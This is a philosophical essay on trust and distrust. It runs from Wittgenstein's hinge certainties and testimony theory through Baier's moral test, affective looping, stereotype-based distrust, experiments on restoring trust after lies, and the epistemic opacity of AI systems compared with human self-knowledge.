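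Lagerspetz and Hertzberg illustrate the point with a letter by Napoleon. A historian can't use the letter to prove that the world is more than two hundred years old, because she can take it to be genuine only if she already accepts that the world existed when he wrote it. Wittgenstein compared beliefs like this to the hinges of a door, and wrote that "if I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." He thought people can raise questions and doubts only because they leave some things undoubted, and that this would be true even if they had time to check everything. Doubting whether the world existed in 1800 wouldn't make a historian more careful, because it would leave her with no documents she could use as evidence.

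People also explain away evidence against their hinges. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, compares hinges to arithmetic. If someone buys two apples and three pears and finds only four pieces of fruit in her bag, she will look for the missing one, not conclude that two and three make four. But some hinges change. Wittgenstein was as certain that he had never been on the moon as he was of anything, and the idea that nobody had been there was a hinge until astronauts landed in 1969. Coliva distinguishes such hinges, which hold only for certain people or periods, from those that every investigation of the world presupposes, such as the existence of physical objects.

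Wittgenstein thought children acquire their hinges by trusting adults. "The child learns by believing the adult," he wrote. "Doubt comes after belief."

### Coliva's case for putting trust first

About thirty remarks in *On Certainty* mention trust, and Coliva builds a general theory from them. She describes trust as a basic stance of openness and unquestioning reliance, which is close to Nguyen's view. People can take this stance towards textbooks, floors, and their own senses and memories, as well as towards each other. She calls it a stance because infants can have it before they can form beliefs for reasons. She uses "hinge trust" to mean trust in its simplest form, not a special variety.

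She thinks trust is prior to reasons in two ways. It is *psychologically* prior because children start out by trusting adults. It is *transcendentally* prior because other things are possible only if there is trust. Without it, nobody could acquire a language or a method of inquiry, and so nobody could have a meaningful doubt. The two claims are not fully independent, since infants who were suspicious of everyone from birth but still learned to talk would be evidence against both.

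According to Coliva, we trust sources before we find out which are reliable, and this trust lets us call some reliable and others not. She adds that if people had waited for enough evidence before trusting each other, the human species would have died out long ago.

Coliva thinks that defining trust as reliance with something added, such as a readiness to feel betrayed, is a "bankrupt" project. She uses two examples to argue that trust and resentment can each occur without the other. In the first, she asks her daughter to put a pot of water on to boil before guests arrive, and trusts her to do it. The daughter forgets and dinner is ten minutes late, but it would be weird to resent her for that. In the second, a demanding parent resents a child's poor marks, although the parent had never trusted the child to get good ones.

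Neither example seems decisive. Holton required only a readiness to feel betrayed, and the mother might well have felt let down if more than ten minutes had been at stake. Coliva herself says it would be strange to describe the demanding parent as relying on his child to do well. If he wasn't relying on the child, a theory that defines trust as reliance plus resentment correctly implies that he didn't trust the child.

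Coliva also presents a dilemma for opponents who say that they are describing trust proper, and that infants have some lesser thing which we also call trust. If the two have nothing in common, using one word for both is confusing, as it is with river banks and savings banks. If they have reliance in common, then reliance by itself is a kind of trust after all. But words often have a broad and a narrow sense. "Drinking", for example, can mean drinking any liquid or only alcohol. Coliva's opponents can accept a broad sense of "trust" that covers infants and climbing ropes, and still ask what more trust between adults involves.

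Her own theory implies that Kant's neighbours trusted him, since they relied on his walks without question. She can still explain why he wouldn't have betrayed them by staying in bed. On her account, trust combines with goodwill, promises and marriage vows to form richer relationships, such as that between faithful spouses, and Kant had no such relationship with people who used him as a clock. Her disagreement with Baier is therefore partly about how to use the word "trust".

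### Whether this is trust at all

Duncan Pritchard agrees with Wittgenstein that nobody can give reasons for hinges, but denies that we trust them. He argues that we could in principle withhold trust and that trust is compatible with some doubt, but that neither is true of our certainty about hinges. Someone who learns that she has no grounds for trusting her accountant should become more cautious, but if she learns from a philosophy book that she has no grounds for believing she has hands, she will still put on her gloves.

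Pritchard thinks that when Wittgenstein does speak of trust, he means a more ordinary kind of certainty. Most people are sure that water boils when heated, although they couldn't give the evidence. They trust the textbooks, and they are right to, because somebody has tested this. Wittgenstein himself noticed the difference. If the water over his gas flame froze, he would be astonished and might leave the matter to physicists. But if he had to doubt that the man in front of him was a friend he had known for years, everything else would seem doubtful too, and he would have nobody to ask.

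Wittgenstein's wording doesn't settle the dispute. He wrote that "a language-game is only possible if one trusts something", but Stern points out that the German verb is closer to "rely on". Coliva knows this and takes it as a sign that the two words are interchangeable. On the point about choice, she replies that people can sometimes choose whether to *start* trusting, but that we can't infer anything from this about the state they are in afterwards.

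Pritchard seems to be right about hands. But the four-step argument concerns teachers, and a child's certainty about them is much more like ordinary trust, because she can lose it and they can let her down. This also makes it hard to accept Coliva's other claim that hinge trust involves dependence but no risk. Perhaps nobody runs a risk by taking the existence of physical objects for granted, but a small child whose parents are liars certainly runs one by trusting them, though she can't know it. Crispin Wright thinks hinge trust does involve risk, and that we are entitled to take that risk because we couldn't inquire into anything otherwise.

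Another doubt is whether someone can trust another person without ever having thought about it. Baier said that people in a library trust the other readers to be looking for books and not for victims. Lagerspetz and Hertzberg ask what this adds to saying that a reader hardly noticed the others. If every absence of suspicion counts as trust, each of us trusts nearly everyone alive, including billions of people we have never thought about. In *Speaking Souls*, Kronqvist (2023) recalls Olli Lagerspetz similarly remarking that it would be peculiar to say he trusts his partner not to stab him in his sleep. As with the dinner guest and the family silver, he doesn't consider it a possibility.

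Young children may be in the same position. Stern imagines a small girl on a long car journey who asks for the first time whether they are nearly there. It doesn't occur to her that her father might say anything but the truth. She doesn't distrust him, but Stern suggests she may not trust him either, because her state comes before the distinction. Hertzberg said much the same in 1988. A child who follows adults "simply behaves in this way", not because he trusts them, and attitudes we can call trusting develop out of it.

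If they are right, the conclusion of the four-step argument should instead be that graded trust depends on something that isn't yet trust. That is much less useful to anyone who wants to defend total trust between adults. The girl in the car is a poor model for a wife who has heard a damaging story about her husband, because the question of trust has already come up for the wife. But parents can betray a baby who is far too young to suspect them, so it is natural to say that the baby trusted them. Lagerspetz and Hertzberg think that either description can be correct, depending on why someone gives it. For example, someone may say that a child trusts her parents in order to reproach them for ignoring her.

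### What Løgstrup meant by calling trust basic

Knud Løgstrup wrote in 1956 that "trust is basic; distrust is the absence of trust." Stern distinguishes four things this could mean. The last column of the table adds the kind of fact that would count against each reading.

| Kind of priority | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | People start out trusting and learn to distrust | Infants who start out suspicious |
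| Transcendental | Practices such as speech need people to be mostly trustworthy, so trust is the reasonable default | A working language among habitual liars |
| Value | Trust is good, and distrust is a lack of it, as illness is a lack of health | Distrust that is part of living well |
| Ontological | Human life needs trust in order to work properly, but doesn't need distrust | A need for distrust even where nobody is selfish |

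Løgstrup sometimes seemed to make the psychological claim. The Danish writer Henrik Stangerup objected that people begin by distrusting each other and come to trust only through love or friendship. Løgstrup answered that Stangerup was using "first" to mean first in time, while he himself meant first in rank.

Løgstrup's remarks about speech suggest the transcendental claim. He drew on an incident in which a Nazi officer questioned Løgstrup's wife about where her husband was. A person in that situation knows that anything she says may get someone killed, yet she keeps thinking she could talk the officer out of it. Løgstrup concluded that holding back goes against the nature of speech. Even a liar depends on openness, because his lie works only if the listener thinks he is sincere. This is a good reason to think that most speech has to be honest. But Stern notes that the argument supports trust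 only as a prediction about what speakers will do, whereas Løgstrup cared about trust in which one person lays herself open to another and expects him to respond to that.

Stern therefore thinks that Løgstrup's main claims were about value and about what human life requires. On Løgstrup's view, someone who distrusts a man substitutes a picture for the man himself and leaves him no room to change. Stern's example is the bishop in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, who gives a bed to Jean Valjean, a convict just out of prison. Valjean shows his yellow paper, which describes him as very dangerous, but the bishop isn't interested and never asks what he did. The housekeeper is horrified, and that night Valjean does steal the silver. But when the police bring him back, the bishop says it was a gift, and Valjean eventually becomes an honest man.

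The bishop's attitude is admirable, but it doesn't show that distrust is like an illness. Distrust might be more like pain, which nobody wants for its own sake, but people born unable to feel it keep injuring themselves. Løgstrup would say that we need distrust only because people are selfish. Yet even if nobody were selfish, a patient would still have to be wary of a surgeon with shaky hands, unless doubting someone's skill isn't distrust, as D'Cruz might say.

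Løgstrup also denied that the value of trust could be anyone's reason for trusting. If the bishop had let Valjean in only to preserve his own cheerful view of the world, he would have been thinking about himself rather than trusting Valjean. Hieronymi reaches a similar conclusion from her account of belief.

### Believing what people say

The same dispute has a longer history in the theory of *testimony*, the philosophers' word for anything people tell each other. David Hume argued in 1748 that we should believe witnesses only because experience has shown that what people report usually matches the facts. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that if we learned from experience to believe people, small children would believe the least, since they have the least experience. In fact they believe nearly everything, and experience teaches them to be more careful. Reid thought that nature had given us matching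 tendencies to tell the truth and to believe what we hear.

Reid was probably right about how belief in testimony begins. Hume could answer that he was asking what justifies an adult in believing people, not how she came to do it. But it is hard for an adult to meet his demand for support from experience, as C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992). If "experience" means everyone's experience, she knows about nearly all of it from what others have told her, so the argument is circular. If it means only her own, there is too little of it. Suppose she believes 10,000 things because people told her, and she has checked 100 of them and found 97 true. Those 100 are the things that are easy to check, such as where the post office is, rather than a random sample, so they show very little about whether historians are right about Rome.

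Tyler Burge proposed in 1993 that people don't need to meet such a demand. In his view, a listener who understands a statement that a speaker presents as true is entitled to accept it unless she has stronger reasons not to. Coliva holds a related view, in which the assumption that speakers are sincere and know what they are talking about is a hinge. She thinks this assumption, together with what a speaker says, justifies the listener in believing it if there are no defeaters.

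Elizabeth Fricker objected in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that such a view gives people permission to believe without thinking. She argues that adults know people lie and make mistakes, so they ought to watch each speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence. She doesn't ask anyone to prove that testimony in general is reliable, and she allows that children have to start with simple trust.

People are not very good at one part of this task, detecting lies. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of experiments on lie detection. On average, people correctly judged 47% of lies to be lies, but wrongly judged 39% of true statements to be lies. Suppose a woman hears 1,000 statements, of which 50 are lies, and rejects those that strike her as lies. At these rates, she would reject about 24 lies and about 370 truths. A statement she rejected would have about a 6% chance of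 being a lie, compared with 5% for all the statements she heard.

Fricker's advice makes more sense if listeners pay attention to speakers' motives and knowledge instead of their faces. A man buying a used car should believe the dealer about the way to the station but not about the engine. Burge could agree, since the dealer's interest in the sale is a reason for doubt. The two views therefore differ mainly when a listener has no evidence for or against a speaker. Adults are rarely in that position, because they nearly always have some idea of what this kind of person is likely to know and whether he has anything to gain by lying. Fricker's view therefore seems to describe adults better, though Burge's principle seems to be the better description of a child's situation.

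### A child who finds out that her mother was wrong

Suppose a girl called Nina learns to talk, count and read from her mother, who also tells her that bats are blind. At nine, Nina reads in a library book that bats can see. She can read the book only because her mother taught her to read, and she could not have learned without trusting her mother. So Nina needed that early trust, even though it also led her to believe something false.

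Nina can give up any one thing her mother taught her while relying on the rest, but she can't give up everything at once. She doesn't have to reject the book just because she trusted her mother first. But it would be silly for her to decide that her mother is unreliable about everything, since she would then have no reason to think that the marks in the book are about bats.

She can also start to grade her trust. If she has now checked 50 things her mother told her about animals, and 48 were true, the café owner's method gives a probability of 49/52, or about 94%, that the next one will be true, which is enough for most conversations about animals. Suppose that when she is fifteen she finds letters from her father, who her mother had always said was dead. This time her mother had lied, about something Nina had no other way of knowing. Nina now has good reason to doubt what her mother has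 told her about the rest of the family, but none to doubt that seven eights are fifty-six.

Coliva can accept all of this. She calls trust the default, but she thinks it becomes rational to distrust someone who has let us down repeatedly or very badly. Whether distrust is rational also depends on the circumstances. A woman who can't make out a face in a dark room has no reason to distrust her eyes, but she does if she can't make it out at noon. Coliva says that small children are not gullible, because gullible people ignore good reasons for doubt, and small children can't yet recognise such reasons, though Nina, at fifteen, can.

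Coliva allows that trust shouldn't always be the starting point. In her example, a couple looking for someone to mind their one-year-old have no evidence against the babysitter, but they should begin by neither trusting nor distrusting her, and check her references. Coliva treats this as an exception made out of prudence. But people also have a lot to lose when they choose a surgeon or hand over their savings, so the exception covers many of the cases in which anyone stops to ask whether to trust. Coleman's rule would explain the couple's caution more simply, because a large possible loss raises the probability that a trustor needs before going ahead.

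So a defender of graded trust can accept the four-step argument and give up very little. *The Value of Trust* holds that trust should *normally* follow the evidence, and an infant who has no evidence and couldn't use any is not a normal case. The argument also doesn't show that a child owes total trust to any particular adult. Nina had to believe somebody in order to learn to talk, but an aunt would have done as well as her mother. If her mother said, "You believed me about everything else, so you must believe me about your father," Nina could fairly answer that she had believed her about everything else because, at two, she was too young to judge what she was told.

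Nina can't stop trusting altogether, though. Lagerspetz and Hertzberg observe that if a friend brought a chemistry set to every restaurant to test the food for poison, we would soon worry about her sanity. Even that friend would be trusting whoever made the set. When Nina checked what her mother had said about bats, she believed an author she had never met.

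## How trust is abused, lost and restored

Nina's mother could lie to her about her father for years because Nina was a small child and had no other way of finding out about him. Trust creates opportunities for this kind of deception. It is also hard to see why slaves would have done anything wrong by betraying the slaveowners who trusted them to cook. Baier complained that the few moral philosophers who discussed trust had assumed that it was good and that disappointing it was nearly always wrong.

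### Baier's test

Baier's main example is an old-fashioned marriage in which the husband leaves the children's upbringing to his wife. Suppose he begins to suspect that she is teaching their sons to reject his values. He controls the money, and she would lose the children if he threw her out. He may sensibly go on trusting her, while watching her more closely, if he is confident that fear will keep her from defying him. She may just as sensibly hide what she is doing. The arrangement could last for decades, but Baier says that something in it is "morally rotten".

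Baier's test asks what each person relies on in the other to keep the relationship going, and whether it would survive the other's finding out. If a husband relies on his wife's love for their children, she can learn this without loving them any less. If he relies on her fear of him, and she has normal pride, she will look for ways to be less afraid once she realises this. Baier considers trust morally bad *to the extent* that either person relies on something that would weaken if the other knew about it, so a marriage can fail the test slightly or badly.

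The test also works when the trustee has the secret. Suppose Helen leaves the family accounts to her husband, Mark, who has gambled away £8,000. He keeps her trust because she never opens letters from the bank. If she learned that he was counting on this, she would open the next letter, so their trust fails the test. A secret alone wouldn't make it fail. If Mark were hiding tickets for a surprise holiday, Helen would trust him no less after finding them.

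Baier allows some exceptions. For example, citizens trust each other not to commit crimes partly because they all fear the police, and nobody minds this. She also admits that the test assumes people have enough self-respect to object when others exploit them. A wife who had grown up thinking that women should fear their husbands might learn that hers was relying on her fear and carry on as before, and their marriage would pass the test. This is a serious weakness, because long exploitation may leave people with little self-respect. The test can therefore provide good evidence of exploitation but can't rule it out.

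The test is also hard for a trustor to apply. To find out whether Mark is relying on her not to open the letters, Helen would have to open them or ask him. Either could damage a sound marriage, and if Mark is dishonest, he will lie. Baier concludes that it may be wiser not to apply the test unless there is already some distrust, but she calls this "a very risky bet" on the justice of the relationships people happen to be in. The bet is riskiest with someone like Mark, because his concealment prevents the distrust that would prompt Helen to apply the test.

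Helen can, however, safely apply half of it. She can ask what *she* relies on in Mark, and whether she would be happy for him to know. If she finds that she relies on his being too timid to cross her, she has learned something uncomfortable about their marriage without opening any letters.

Løgstrup suggests in *The Ethical Demand* that people who abuse our trust must have been unmoved by it, and that this indifference may hurt us more than the practical consequences. If Helen does discover the gambling, the money may therefore upset her less than Mark's apparent indifference. Swindlers do seem indifferent, but Mark may have lain awake feeling ashamed of how completely she trusted him. She might find this easier to forgive, though she would be no safer with him in charge of the accounts.

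### Between trust and distrust

Most philosophers think that a person can stop trusting someone without starting to distrust him. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described this state as being "suspended between" trust and distrust. D'Cruz reports Hawley's point that someone who wrongly distrusts a colleague owes him an apology, but someone who merely fails to notice how reliable the colleague is does not.

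Faulkner accepts that there is a neutral state between trusting and distrusting someone to do something, but not when trust in a *person* is lost. He thinks a woman who stops presuming that her partner is faithful is left with distrust.

D'Cruz replies that this shows at most what happens when trust is lost. There may still be a neutral state for people who never had any trust to lose, such as strangers. He also thinks trust can be lost without leaving distrust, as when the retired teacher learned that a regulator had been watching her adviser. Faulkner could answer that the teacher had trusted the adviser only with her savings, not as a person.

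A better counterexample is a friendship that fades. At eighteen, a woman would have trusted her best friend with any secret. They moved to different cities, and twenty years later she no longer presumes he would keep one. She has lost the trust she had in him, but she doesn't think badly of him and would probably enjoy finding out what he is like now.

Faulkner seems right that a middle position between trust and distrust is uncomfortable for two people who live together. If Helen tells Mark that she neither trusts nor distrusts him, he will hear an accusation, because they both know she used to take his trustworthiness for granted. Neutrality may be possible in a marriage without lasting long.

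### Whether total trust collapses

If there were no middle ground between total trust and none, we might expect total trust to collapse where graded trust would only decline. The café owner's estimate of her baker fell by a few hundredths after a broken promise, but people who discover an affair often say that everything changed in a moment. Whether trust collapses like this seems to depend on in what respect it was total.

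Trust that resists evidence is the most likely to collapse, because the evidence accumulates in the meantime. Suppose Helen begins with a 1% suspicion that Mark is hiding money troubles. Over a year his card is declined, a bank letter goes missing, he is vague about his bonus, and he sells his camera. Suppose these signs are independent, and each is five times more likely if he is hiding something. A wife who took account of each sign would raise her estimate from 1% to about 5%, 20%, 56% and finally 86%. Helen explains each one away and stays at 1%. Then she finds a betting slip, which is no stronger evidence than the other signs but makes her reconsider all four. Her estimate jumps from 1% to 97% in one evening, whereas the other wife's rises from 86% to 97%.

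Trust that consists of not checking can also end suddenly, because it is difficult to only half-wonder about something. Nguyen still relied on other drivers after his crash, but he couldn't stop watching them. Trust that is total in scope may shrink one area at a time, as it did for the wife whose husband read her diary. Loyalty that nothing would end doesn't collapse, but it may continue with very little confidence. The mother whose son steals from her, for example, has already lost most of what Helen is about to lose.

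A sudden collapse of trust in a person may only show how many warning signs the trustor had been explaining away, so it is poor evidence that such trust is all-or-nothing.

### How distrust feeds itself

Distrust can also grow without new evidence to justify it. Jones (2018), in *Trust Distrust and Affective Looping*, explains this by treating trust and distrust as partly emotional. Fear and contempt drive out trust, and compassion drives out distrust, by changing how people interpret what others do and why. The new interpretations then seem to justify the emotion, which grows stronger and affects the next interpretation. Jones calls this *affective looping*.

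Suppose Mark has stopped gambling and brings Helen flowers. She is still angry, so she takes them as a sign of guilt. If he had brought none, she would have taken that as a sign that he no longer cared about making it up to her. Either way she becomes more suspicious and thinks the evidence is the reason. D'Cruz cites a similar observation by Trudy Govier, that people who distrust someone tend to treat even that person's good behaviour as misleading.

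Helen's reasoning breaks a rule of probability. Her present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might have by the evening, weighted by how likely each one is. If flowers would make her more suspicious, their absence should make her less so. To check whether she is in a loop, she can ask herself before Mark comes home what he could do to reassure her. If the answer is "nothing", his behaviour is no longer driving her suspicion.

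Experiments support the first step, from emotion to trust. In five experiments, Dunn and Schweitzer found that people who were happy or grateful for unrelated reasons trusted others more, and that angry people trusted them less. The effect disappeared when people knew what had caused their mood, or knew the other person well. Knowing each other well may not protect spouses from looping, though, because the experiments tested moods with unrelated causes, and Helen's anger is about Mark.

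D'Cruz describes two other features of distrust that Jones identified earlier. Distrust can be *recalcitrant*, as when Helen believes Mark has reformed but still feels sick when he picks up his phone. It can also *spill over* onto people who have done nothing wrong. A man cheated by one builder may become wary of all builders, and politicians can use a single shocking crime by a refugee to make people afraid of refugees in general.

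Jones doesn't think that looping is always bad when it supports distrust, or always good when it supports trust. This seems right. A woman whose husband hits her and then apologises movingly may need to keep distrusting him. If compassion overcame her distrust each time, he could go on hurting her.

### Distrust that follows stereotypes

Some people are distrusted before they have done anything. The philosopher Laurence Thomas, who is Black, wrote in *Ebony* magazine in 1990 that he had sometimes looked over his shoulder for whatever was frightening a white passer-by, before realising it was him. D’Cruz quotes Thomas's view that Black men in America lack the "public trust", however respectably they dress. A person has the public trust when strangers take them to be decent.

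Thomas thought such distrust can damage the people who are distrusted. As D'Cruz explains, someone who believes nothing he does will earn trust has less reason to try, and gets fewer chances to show himself or anyone else that he is trustworthy. Carl Word, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper found something similar in job interviews in 1974. White interviewers sat further away from Black applicants than from white ones and ended their interviews sooner. When the researchers trained interviewers to treat some *white* applicants just as coldly, those applicants performed worse than the others. An employer who saw only their performance might have thought his low opinion of them was correct.

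Distrust also prevents people from finding out that they are wrong. Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning (2010) had people watch short videos of strangers and decide whether to trust each one with money in an economic game. On average, they greatly underestimated how many were trustworthy. Those who learned what every stranger had done became less cynical than those who learned only about the strangers they had trusted. Outside the laboratory, people nearly always learn only about those they trusted.

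Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky (2017) found discrimination of this kind when they sent booking requests to about 6,400 Airbnb hosts. The requests were identical except for the guests' names, and hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. The difference was largest among hosts who had never had an African American guest. These hosts may have remained suspicious because they never learned otherwise, or they may have been more prejudiced to begin with and so never accepted such a guest.

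D'Cruz calls his remedy *humble trust*. A person who practises it doubts whether her feelings of trust and distrust are justified, is curious about who might respond well to being trusted, and is committed to not distrusting trustworthy people. The landlady who warms to people with her own accent would treat her unease about other tenants as a fact about herself, and would sometimes rent one of them a room anyway.

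D'Cruz's remedy is more modest than Gandhi's advice that "brave people disdain distrust". D'Cruz discusses this advice and asks what right we have to be brave on behalf of people in more danger than we are. A landlady may risk a month's rent to correct her own bias, but she shouldn't risk the safety of her other lodgers. Distrust can also protect the weak. Meena Krishnamurthy argues that Martin Luther King was right to distrust white moderates, who he thought had good reasons to support racial justice but were too afraid or passive to act on them. D'Cruz's remedy therefore seems best suited to people who have the power to exclude others and little to lose by being wrong. It would be bad advice for Helen, whose suspicion of Mark came from what he did.

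People who suffer unjustified distrust have few good ways to respond. D'Cruz imagines a shopper who zips up her bag at the door and keeps her hands in view, which may only make her look like a practised thief. If she challenges the guard following her, he can deny it, perhaps sincerely. If she is patient with him, she may have to suppress anger she is entitled to feel. D'Cruz thinks acting as though one were trusted can sometimes help, because people who feel trusted tend to look trustworthy. But this leaves most of the effort to the innocent person, which is a good reason to expect humility from the guard instead.

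### Experiments on losing and regaining trust

Baier held that trust is easier to maintain than to start, and "never hard to destroy". The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. In 1993 he asked 103 students to imagine living near a large nuclear power plant and gave them 45 invented news items about it. They rated how strongly each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, from 1 (very little) to 7 (very powerfully). Bad news had a much stronger effect than good news. News that officials had covered up a safety problem lowered trust a lot, while news of a year without reported problems raised it little. One of the few good news items with a strong effect was that a board of local citizens would have the legal power to shut the plant down, which is arguably a reason to worry less about whether the managers deserve trust.

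Slovic's students were predicting how they would react to imaginary events, so his numbers are only a rough guide to how people respond to real ones. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) found a similar asymmetry when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But the effect of the news also depended on what people already thought of the food, as we would expect from Jones's account of interpretation.

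Being hard on people who fail us can be rational, because good behaviour is often weak evidence of trustworthiness. Untrustworthy people behave well most of the time too. Suppose a well-run plant has a 90% chance of going a year without a reported problem, a badly run one has a 70% chance, and a cover-up is ten times more likely to be discovered at the badly run plant. A year without a reported problem multiplies the odds that a plant is well run by only about 1.3, so it would take more than nine such years to offset one discovered cover-up.

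Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow (2006) tested whether trust can recover. Their 262 participants played seven rounds of a trust game, in which they could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, which tripled it to $18. The experimenters had fixed the partner's moves in advance. He kept everything in the early rounds, then began to return half each round. In some versions he also lied about what he would do, and in some he later apologised or promised to change.

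When the partner had not lied, participants' trust recovered well after they had seen a run of good behaviour, and a promise made it recover faster. If he had lied, their trust never fully recovered, even when he apologised, promised to do better and then behaved just as well as a partner who had not lied. A promise also helped less if he had already lied.

This makes sense on the graded view. A selfish partner who starts returning money has probably decided that cooperation pays. A liar who starts returning it may be preparing another trick, as the patient fraud did by keeping every small promise, so the liar's good behaviour is weaker evidence of change.

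Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) found that the right response also depends on the kind of failure. They showed people a filmed job interview with an accountant accused of mishandling a client's tax return. When she was accused of not understanding the rules, an apology restored more trust than a denial. When she was accused of breaking them on purpose, a denial worked better. An apology for incompetence suggests that the person will learn, whereas an apology for dishonesty mainly confirms that she was dishonest. This gives guilty people a reason to lie, though Schweitzer's results suggest that they will lose a lot of trust if anyone finds out.

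People who have broken their word can regain trust by apologising. Schniter and Sheremeta's *Predictable and Predictive Emotions* studies why messages that cost nothing to send so often persuade players in trust games to trust promise-breakers again. It may also matter whether the injured person thinks people can change. Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Wood (2010) led some participants to believe that moral character can change and others to believe it is fixed. After a breach followed by an apology and some better behaviour, the first group was more willing to trust again.

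### From strangers to spouses

In these experiments, Schweitzer and his colleagues could make two partners behave identically except that one had lied, and decide at random who met which, which researchers cannot do with real marriages. If liars' marriages end more often than others, the reason might be that liars also drink more or earn less. The experiments are therefore good evidence that deception does damage beyond the loss it conceals, and it would be surprising if this were true of strangers but not of spouses.

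They are much weaker evidence about how *long* the damage lasts. "Never recovered" means not within seven rounds, a short time compared with a marriage. The players had only a few dollars at stake, and no children or mortgage to give them a reason to keep trying. They also had no past together to reconsider. When Helen finds the betting slip, she has to reconsider a year of answers that she had accepted, and perhaps the holiday that Mark said they couldn't afford.

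It is also unclear what the players regain when they start passing money again. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer review work on economic games and argue that people trust strangers partly because of social norms, not only because they expect to gain. A player who passes his $6 because it would be rude to treat a repentant partner as a crook is relying on the partner again, but he may not think any better of him. Similarly, Sam stopped checking up on Susan after her affair, though he still seriously doubted her.

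Baier thinks a relationship of trust will soon fail if the trustor never forgives and the trustee can't bear criticism. The trustor needs to be tactful and forgiving, and the trustee must be willing to accept forgiveness and to forgive unfair complaints. Forgiving unfair complaints is a lot to ask of an innocent trustee, but it is reasonable to ask it of Mark. If Helen accuses him of gambling on an evening when he was only stuck in traffic, he should remember why she suspected it.

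Mark could also offer to show Helen every bank statement. This would end the concealment their old trust depended on, and because he offered, she wouldn't have to spy on him. But after two years of clean statements, she would know only that he doesn't gamble when she is looking. To find out whether he can be trusted when she isn't, she would eventually have to leave a statement unread. She could begin with an account that holds £200.

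## Trusting agents whose inner workings are hidden

An *opaque agent* is a person, institution or machine whose reasons for acting are hidden from the trustor. Even if Mark shows Helen his bank statements, for example, she has to infer his intentions from what he does and what he tells her. A patient is in much the same position with her surgeon, and so is a doctor who uses a computer program to read X-rays. Philosophers have written a lot about opaque agents lately because many artificial intelligence (AI) systems are opaque even to the people who build them.

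### Seeing how something works and knowing whether it works

The usual definition of opacity comes from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who was writing about computer simulations. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes his definition, on which a process is *epistemically opaque* to someone at a certain time if she doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Durán and Formanek take these to be the steps that would justify believing the result. She may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them too quickly, or she may have them all and still be unable to check them in the time she has.

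An engineer who knows how a processor works could explain every step of a program that only prints "hello world", so that program isn't opaque to her. A large climate simulation is *essentially* opaque to everyone, because no human could ever check all of it.

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network contains a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts little by little until the network's answers fit a large number of examples. Nobody chooses the individual numbers. Reading 100 billion of them at one per second would take more than 3,000 years and still wouldn't reveal what most of them are for. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which seems right, since an engineer may understand some parts of a system and not others. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, adds that some opacity doesn't come from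 the observer's limitations.

Being unable to see *how* something works is different from being unable to tell *whether* it works. Either can occur without the other.

| | She can tell whether it works | She can't tell whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| She can see how it works | A bicycle she rides every day | A new kind of lock that no burglar has tried to pick |
| She can't see how it works | Aspirin, for a patient in 1950 | A stranger's tip for a horse race |

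In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) give the example of a program whose output shows that it classified a mole as a melanoma because the mole was asymmetrical and more than 6 mm across. The doctor would then know how the program reached its answer, but not whether the answer was correct.

### How well people know themselves

People are partly opaque even to themselves. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the rightmost pair and only 12% the leftmost. None of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether it could have influenced them, nearly all said no.

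Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe what causes their choices, and instead explain those choices using common ideas about why people do things, much as an outsider would. This can't be true of every explanation, since a woman who says she is buying stockings because her last pair tore is surely right. But their finding means that a sincere explanation can be false.

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers argued that we learn about our own judgements and decisions much as we learn about other people's, by interpreting evidence. We have more evidence about ourselves, because we can also notice our inner speech and mental images, but we never see the decisions directly. If he is right, Mark could sincerely tell Helen that he has decided to stop gambling and be mistaken about whether he has.

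Opaque processes are also much older than computers. According to a 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, people once used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms, in nature and in the mind, when they could see the beginning and end but not what happened in between.

### Whether machines face a double standard

If people can't see how they reach their own decisions, it may be unfair to demand that machines explain theirs. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, agree that transparency is desirable but worry that the standard for automated decisions is unrealistically high, perhaps because people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A bank manager can give reasons for refusing a loan, but those reasons may have had little to do with his decision.

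Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out that argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that, if they are, people are wrong to object that opaque AI should be more transparent.

There is some evidence that people overestimate how well they understand each other. Young (2022) reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who noted that judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision. They think we wrongly believe that we understand how such people decide. They suggest that we imagine how we would decide ourselves and assume that other people do the same, but that we make this assumption less readily about algorithms.

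Even so, the second premise seems false, because we have other grounds for trusting people besides their explanations. Hill's own reply is that the worry about AI was always that it is opaque in a different way than we are, not that it is more opaque.

Human abilities come in familiar combinations, so a small sample of what a person can do is good evidence about the rest. Britain's practical driving test takes about 40 minutes, which is enough for a seventeen-year-old because the examiner already knows a great deal about human beings, such as that someone who stops for pedestrians will also stop for a child in a costume. Nobody would license a self-driving car on the strength of the same test, because an AI system's abilities may be combined quite differently. A radiologist who can spot a hairline fracture will also notice if someone hands her an X-ray of a dog, but a program that finds as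 many fractures might miss the difference and report that the patient is in good health.

The Scientific American essay *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* calls AI systems "alien minds" and argues that trust depends on social norms and basic predictability, neither of which AI designers typically build in.

This reply is consistent with Bonezzi's research, which suggests that our sense of understanding how other people decide is an illusion. We can predict what people will do without that understanding. A man can predict that his sister will be furious if he forgets her birthday without having any idea how her brain produces anger.

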